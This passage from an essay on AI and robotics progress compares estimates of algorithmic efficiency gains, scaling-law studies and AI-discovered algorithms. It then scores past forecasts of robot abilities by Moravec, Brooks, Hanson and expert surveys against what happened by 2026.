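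Christiano's account fits the timing of AlphaGo's success, while Yudkowsky's fits the size of its lead over its rivals. If Christiano is right about what caused that lead, robotics should produce fewer such leaps now than it could have ten years ago, because dozens of well-funded companies are trying the same things.

### Image and language models

At OpenAI, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computing it took to match the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2019, newer methods needed 44 times less. Efficiency had doubled about every 15 months, while hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

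Language models are harder to measure, since hardly anyone retrains old designs at modern sizes. Ho and colleagues instead collected published results for about 231 models and fitted a scaling law, like the ones for robot data but with two inputs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers let the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, even for a model of unchanged size, and chose the percentages that best matched the results. The computing needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months.

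This figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years implies a total gain of anywhere from about 190-fold to 17 million-fold. Nobody observed a 22,000-fold gain directly. The method also cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cleaner training text, so some of the gain may come from data.

The study closest to robotics is Dorner's, which Ho and colleagues review. It tracked how much practice reinforcement learning algorithms needed in video games and on simulated bodies. The amount of practice the best algorithms needed halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. Reducing practice matters more than reducing computation for a robot that learns in the real world, because practice wears it out.

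### Gains that grow with the size of the computer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much extra computing each model needed. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage with the improvements combined was only 7.9-fold.

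They then repeated the comparison at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with size. To reach one level of error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer, and to reach a lower level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to 2023 computing budgets gives a factor of 352.

The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a new rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger network and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of the budget into the network. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times as much computing, the OpenAI rule makes the network about 29 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much text, while DeepMind's rule multiplies each by ten.

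| Change | Estimated gain by 2023 | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| New split between network and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

This is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, while GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Ho's estimate is also 6.5 times the total found here. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap may come from better data, many small improvements or errors in their own curves.

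If the pattern holds, though, it is hard to divide progress between algorithms and hardware, because the gain from a better algorithm depends on how much computing is used. Suppose a method's advantage over its predecessor grows with the fourth root of the computing used, and is tenfold in a small laboratory. A company with 10,000 times as much computing would get a hundredfold advantage from the same method. Anyone measuring progress at the frontier would record a further tenfold gain from algorithms, though nobody had thought of anything new. The further gain can't be credited to hardware alone either, because the older method would have used the same chips much less efficiently.

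The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each word. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over plain transformers stays constant at twofold.

Computing power also helped researchers make these discoveries, as Moravec had argued it would. OpenAI's rule was wrong partly because its researchers had derived it from small models, and the error became serious only at larger sizes. The transformer supports Yudkowsky's side of his dispute with Hanson, since one design mattered more than many small improvements, but a researcher with a small computer would have seen only a modest gain from it.

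### Sudden jumps in other technologies

A single influential design may not produce a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts looked for such jumps by measuring how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, a new technology delivered at once. The ImageNet contest can illustrate this measure. The winner's error was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 15.3% in 2012. It fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and 10.5 points in 2012, so the 2012 drop equaled a little over four years of progress at the earlier rate.

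*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) examines 37 technology trends and identifies ten events that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress. Some needed new science, including the first nuclear weapons and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than any before it. Others, such as the steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge, were mostly much bigger versions of familiar things. A jump can therefore come from someone's willingness to pay for size, which is also how Christiano explains AlphaGo.

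AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists another 53 jumps that were smaller or less certain. The group did not choose its trends at random, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often jumps happen in general. They do show that very large jumps are possible.

### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods that can use more computing, above all search and learning, eventually work better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The chess program Stockfish is a later example. In 2024 its developers deleted the last of their hand-written formulas for judging a position.

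Brooks answered within a week that convolutional networks relied on human design as well as learning. People had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, and making the network learn that as well would multiply the computation needed. People had also labelled the photographs. Brooks wanted to count everything a method requires, including human ingenuity, and doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

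Sutton's rule describes fairly well which ideas last, since the transformer won because it makes good use of larger computers. But people had to design it, which is Brooks's point, and that point matters especially in robotics. ANYmal learned to walk by a very general method, but only after engineers had measured its motors and improved the simulator. A chess program can get unlimited practice from a page of rules, but no simulator is yet good enough to provide that for a robot hand feeling for a key in a pocket.

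### Algorithms found by AI

The view that breakthroughs can't be scheduled dates from a time when people had to find them all. By October 2026, OpenAI had published solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company then published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain hard problems. Two results from November concern computations that robots use.

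The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and robots use it to process radar and sound. Since 1965 the standard method has needed about N log N operations for N samples. In October OpenAI showed how to do it in N(log N)^(1−ε) operations, where ε is 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, that reduces the number of operations by about three parts in ten trillion. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing but of no practical value for now. On November 24 OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N√(log N) operations in a model that counts only weighted sums of two values.

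In theory, that is a much bigger improvement. With a million samples, taking the square root of the logarithm turns a factor of 20 into one of roughly 4.5. Maier (2026) calculates in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the saving is therefore at most four- to fivefold. But the model leaves out the time spent moving data in memory, which dominates in practice, and OpenAI gave no working program. For a radar reading of 1,024 samples, the transform could be three times faster at best. If the transform takes 5% of a robot's computing time, that speedup would save only about 3% of the total.

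A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as distance, that connects every point in a network. One use is grouping laser points into objects. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Song, Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman (2026) give a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and describe their own part as checking and simplifying.

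The problem had been open for decades, but older methods were already extremely close to linear time. Cristian points out in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that the best method without random choices exceeded it by a factor of at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. A method with random choices had reached linear time in 1995. Motion planners also build trees and networks, but they spend most of their time checking for collisions, which the new algorithm doesn't speed up.

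Neither result has so far sped up any practical robot computation. Human theorists made the same kind of advance in 2022, when six of them found a nearly ideal method for calculating how much traffic a network can carry, but it helped only on networks far larger than real ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Achieve ‘Absurdly Fast’ Algorithm for Network Flow* (2022). Such theorems describe how the work grows as a problem becomes enormous, whereas a robot arm has only seven joints. The 500-fold planning speed-up came from reorganising code for chips that people already owned.

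AI systems can also do that more practical kind of work. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave single Astra agents optimization problems that existing software had failed to solve, including ten in mixed-integer programming. Astra wrote a specialized program for each and outperformed the human-designed solvers, taking about half an hour on average. That is far too slow for a robot trying to avoid a collision, but a factory could well use Astra overnight to schedule its robots.

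Individual discoveries have not become easier to predict. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, but one arrived about a month later, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. One step in the proof in OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication was a result about logic circuits that theorists had sought since the early 1970s. The paper did not announce this result, and two outside researchers noticed it while reading the proof (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*).

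The overall rate of breakthroughs may still become more predictable, even if nobody knows which attempts will succeed. Moravec's researchers needed to make enough attempts, and AI agents can make a great many. If a field averages one breakthrough every ten years, the chance of seeing one in a given year is under 10%. If it averages ten a year, a year without any would be extremely unlikely, and the total would usually fall between 7 and 13.

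### Robot rewards and control code

In robotics AI has so far mostly taken over the tuning. Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, used GPT-4 to write the rewards for reinforcement learning:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, then writes 16 possible reward formulas.
2. The simulator trains a policy with each of them.
3. GPT-4 receives the results for the best formula and writes 16 new versions. The process runs for five rounds.

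Eureka's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A 2024 follow-up also set how the simulated conditions varied, and a real four-legged robot trained this way balanced on a yoga ball.

Faster simulation made it practical to run searches that rely on a language model's guesses. One such search trains 80 policies. That takes about 27 hours of computing if each policy takes 20 minutes, as ANYmal's policy for rough ground did on a graphics chip. It would take 400 days if each policy took 120 hours, as in the slowest earlier project.

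Language models have written control code for robots since at least 2022, when Google researchers used one to combine ready-made functions for seeing and moving. Astra scored higher on Nvidia's simulated tasks when it could write its own code, which suggests that this approach now works well. But Eureka and Google's system both used learning methods and robot functions that people had already built, and neither produced a new method comparable to random sampling in motion planning.

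Testing may delay such discoveries more in robotics than in mathematics. According to Maier, a blogger rechecked OpenAI's Fourier proof on a home computer in about four hours. If an AI system proposed a way to load dishwashers that raised a robot's success rate from 50% to 55%, a laboratory would need about 1,600 trials each of the old and new methods to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. At two minutes per trial, that would take more than 100 hours on a real robot, and someone would have to put the dishes back between trials.

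## How forecasts of robot progress turned out

If robotics advances mainly because parts get cheaper, people who extend past trends should get their dates roughly right. If it depends on discoveries whose timing nobody can predict, some abilities should arrive years earlier than forecast and others years later. Enough forecasts have now reached their target dates to check this.

The fair way to score a forecast is by its own wording. A demonstration is enough to confirm a forecast that a laboratory could do something, but a forecast of a product comes true only if customers use it without the maker's engineers present. Many forecasts are too vague to test either way. Any collection of old forecasts is also biased, because people remember the most spectacular hits and misses.

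### Moravec's four generations of robots

Moravec tied his dates to computer speed. His book *Robot*, from the late 1990s, describes four generations of general-purpose robots:

| Generation | Date | Computer speed | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 3,000 MIPS (a lizard) | Many different chores, from stored programs |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS (a mouse) | Learning from success and failure |
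| Third | 2030 | 3 million MIPS (a monkey) | Rehearsing a task in simulation first |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million MIPS (a human) | Human-like reasoning |

Computer speed in the table rises about 33,000-fold in thirty years, doubling every two years. The table combines a forecast that affordable computers would reach these speeds with one that robots carrying such computers would have the listed abilities.

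The hardware forecast did very well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach 100 trillion operations a second, the fourth generation's speed, by about 2030. In 2025, Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale for $1,999. It can do about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. It reaches that speed only when it does thousands of similar calculations at once, but neural networks consist mostly of such calculations. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) describes $3 processors from household appliances that outperform the main processors of robots built 15 years earlier.

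Moravec's forecast of robots' abilities did badly. The PR2 robot of 2010, with 16 processor cores, had more computing power than his first generation needed, but a research group took two months to program it to fold towels. Sixteen years later, no robot does general housework unaided. The abilities also came in a different order than he predicted. Moravec put reasoning last, but in 2026 language models were proving famous theorems, while none of the nine in the Artificial Analysis trial could put laundry into a simulated washing machine.

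Moravec changed his hardware dates several times before he settled on 2030. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain in about ten years by wiring together a million chips. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to do it in about 20 years, if people worked as hard at it as the weapons laboratories did. Nobody paid for either project. He also raised his estimate of the brain's speed from one trillion operations a second to 100 trillion. If computing power doubles every two years, that error alone delays the date by 13 years. The trend in computing prices that he was extending held throughout.

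Moravec recalls that McCarthy thought computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The forecast had no date, so nobody can score it.

Pratt also didn't say how soon he expected cloud robotics and deep learning to set off a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth". Deep learning has transformed robotics, and shipments of humanoids roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. But few of them do physical work, and robots still share little of their experience. Eleven years on, his forecast could count as right, early or wrong, depending on the timescale he meant.

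### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most predict that something will not happen before a given year. In the latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), he scores seven more before their dates have arrived and leaves 19 open.

| Prediction | Not before | Brooks's verdict |
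|---|---|---|
| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | 2028 | Correct; no solid demonstration of even one task |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 for a demonstration, 2028 in use | Correct; no plausible demonstration |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 for a demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product | No demonstration yet; 2030 now looks too early |
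| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct; Waymo plans to reach ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major city | 2032 | Similar service eight years early, but with human help |

Brooks's forecasts have a good record, although many readers considered him a pessimist in 2018. He concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

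However, "not before 2028" is an easy forecast to get right. It is correct if the robot arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never, so it gives little idea of when to expect one. Brooks also applied different rules to the two taxi predictions. He now accepts services in which remote staff can step in when he judges the 50-city prediction, but he counts that help as a reason why the 2032 prediction has not failed. If remote help is acceptable in both cases, his 2032 date was eight years too late for the most important robot product of the period. He also objects that Waymo often won't drop him at his own door, so a strict judge could still side with him.

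### The promised dates for driverless cars

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also lists 20 predictions about driverless cars that senior executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks judges that none had come true by then. Eighteen independent predictions with a 20% chance each would have a 98% chance of at least one success, but these were not independent, because the executives were competing for the same investors and probably believed one another's announcements. Brooks is also a strict judge. Someone who accepts remote help for the cars might count Waymo's 2020 public service in the Phoenix suburbs towards any forecast that promised only driverless taxis somewhere.

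The accuracy of short-term promises varied with what a company already had on the road. Tesla's chief executive said in October 2025 that its supervised taxi service in Austin would grow from 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year, and a month later cut that figure to about 60. The service was also supposed to reach six more metropolitan areas that year but reached none. Waymo promised to launch in two new cities in 2025 and did so, but it later fell far short of its 2026 target for weekly rides.

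In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks attributes such misses to people confusing four speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Publicity about it can spread within months. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, and machines take longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years. Brooks first heard a talk about Dickmanns's self-driving van in 1987 and first rode in one of Google's cars in 2012. An executive who had seen a good demonstration in 2017 could easily assume that the remaining work would move as fast as the publicity.

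These periods come from examples that Brooks chose, so they may not hold for other technologies. A current forecast will test them. The head of one humanoid company says that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030, which means about 13 million robots. If the industry ships 60,000 in 2026, shipments would have to multiply by about 3.5 every year until 2030, even if every robot went to an American home. Humanoid shipments did grow that fast in the first half of 2026, but from a very small base. Brooks knows of no technology that has spread through homes nearly that fast.

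### Hanson's survey of distances

Starting in 2012, Hanson asked AI researchers what share of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years, rather than asking them for dates. They had to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they could not pick its successes afterwards. Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* lists the answers, including two about robots. In 2014 Aaron Dollar put progress in robotic grasping and manipulation at less than 1%, with noticeable acceleration. In 2016 Jeff Legault put progress in robotics at 5%, with acceleration only in the last five years.

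If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same average rate, the remaining time is

20 × (1 − f)/f years

Legault's estimate of 5% implies 380 years, and Dollar's implies at least 1,980. Hanson thought 5 to 10% was typical across AI, which implies 180 to 380 years, but he concluded more cautiously that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

The formula leaves out the acceleration that both roboticists mentioned, which matters most to the result. If the rate of progress had been doubling every five years and continued to do so, a field that had covered 1% would reach human level in about 33 years instead of 1,980, and one that had covered 5% would need only 21. Neither man gave a rate of acceleration, so these figures are not their forecasts.

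In the table of all answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, four people reported acceleration, all in 2014 or later, after deep learning had become the dominant method in computer vision. Those reports were a better guide to the next decade than the percentages. Claire Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% for language processing implies human-level ability in 2093, but within about ten years progress in language models had made that date implausible.

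The forecast for grasping had mixed results. At a steady 1% per twenty years, the field would have advanced only another 0.6% between 2014 and 2026. In that time, picking robots went from failing in Amazon's first contest to working about as fast as warehouse workers. But Dollar's subfield also includes manipulation, and robots are still bad at jobs such as screwing in a light bulb. The 1% estimate may therefore have been fair, even though it was wrong to assume that progress would continue at the same rate.

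People also disagreed about where the field stood. Dollar gave his estimate two years after Pratt called grasping a solved problem. Pratt was probably thinking of much easier cases, while Dollar was comparing robots with everything a human hand can do.

Later surveys applied a similar method to many more researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2023), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues took each respondent's estimate of past progress in their own area and extended it at a constant rate. The median wait for human-level performance was 19 years. The typical respondent had worked in their area for only five years, all since the arrival of deep learning. The method can therefore give a wait of centuries or decades, depending on which years respondents look back on.

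### Laundry, LEGO and a race through a city

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated when specific tasks, three of them physical, would become feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Some respondents estimated the number of years until a task had an even chance of being feasible, and others estimated the probability that it would be feasible within ten years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the two sets of answers separately.

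| Task | Even chance, all answers combined | Even chance, when asked for years | Chance by 2026, when asked for a probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | 55% | Missed the first date |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialised hardware | 2024–25 | 2026 | 57.5% | Not done by February 2023 |
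| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 2028 | 2026 | 30% | Humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 |

The race forecast was good, and if anything slightly too late. Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) gives the average speed of the winning robot in Beijing. At that speed, it would cover 5 km in under 12 minutes, while Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 track record for that distance is 12:35. The robot needed help after a fall, but the forecast was about feasibility, not a product.

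The other two tasks are harder to score. Scoring the laundry task would take a timed comparison with shop staff. A video of a robot folding clothes is not enough, since the PR2 could already fold towels in 2010. The LEGO task requires a robot to build any set, so building one that its developers have practised with does not count. Bricks also have to line up to well under a millimetre, and the peg experiments suggest that learned policies need the most data for this kind of precision.

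Later surveys did not converge on a date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents in 2019 were more optimistic about LEGO than those in 2016. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks from 2016 with their own surveys of 2022 and 2023, and found that the expected dates had moved later for 15 of them. In 2023 respondents still gave all three physical tasks at least an even chance by 2033. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date for the race moved about three and a half years earlier among respondents who gave years, while the dates for laundry and LEGO hardly changed. But in both 2016 and 2023, researchers expected laundry first, then LEGO, then the race. Only the race has had a clear success, probably because running is much easier to practise in simulation than handling objects.

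*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* checked all 32 tasks from the survey in February 2023, using the Brier score:

average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Ten tasks had been achieved, compared with the roughly nine they expected, but robotics had progressed more slowly than they expected. Multiplying all the forecast times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

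That is a decent forecast of the average speed of AI progress, but weak evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22.

The score also depends on when somebody calculates it. The forecasts gave the race a 10% chance of being feasible by February 2023. It was not feasible by then, so the penalty was only 0.01. The same forecasts gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2026, and by then it had happened, so the penalty was 0.25. The wording of the question matters about as much. Respondents asked for years put laundry at 90% by 2026, while those asked for probabilities put it at 55%.

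The 2016 respondents also estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with less of each input. The median answer was 50% less if algorithms had improved half as much, or if computing costs had fallen about half as far on a logarithmic scale. It was 40% less with half the effort on datasets and 30% less with half as many researchers. These reductions add up to 170%, so the respondents were not dividing progress into separate shares. Respondents in 2023 rated falling computing costs as the most important input, but suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

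### Which kinds of forecast did best

Moravec's forecasts of computer speed and price did best, because he was extending a long, well-measured trend that did not depend on robots. A company's plans for the next year were useful when it already ran the service, as Waymo did. Surveys were fairly accurate about the average pace of AI but poor on individual physical tasks. The worst forecasts were executives' dates for products they had not yet built and attempts to convert the remaining gap between machine and human ability into years.

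The errors went in both directions, as the breakthrough view implies. Language ability and running robots came sooner than many experts expected, and household robots came later. But the delays are weaker evidence for that view than they seem, because a forecaster who knew exactly which algorithms were coming could still have missed the date by years. Driverless cars could already handle ordinary streets in 2017, and much of the delay since then came from handling rare situations, gathering safety evidence and building a fleet.
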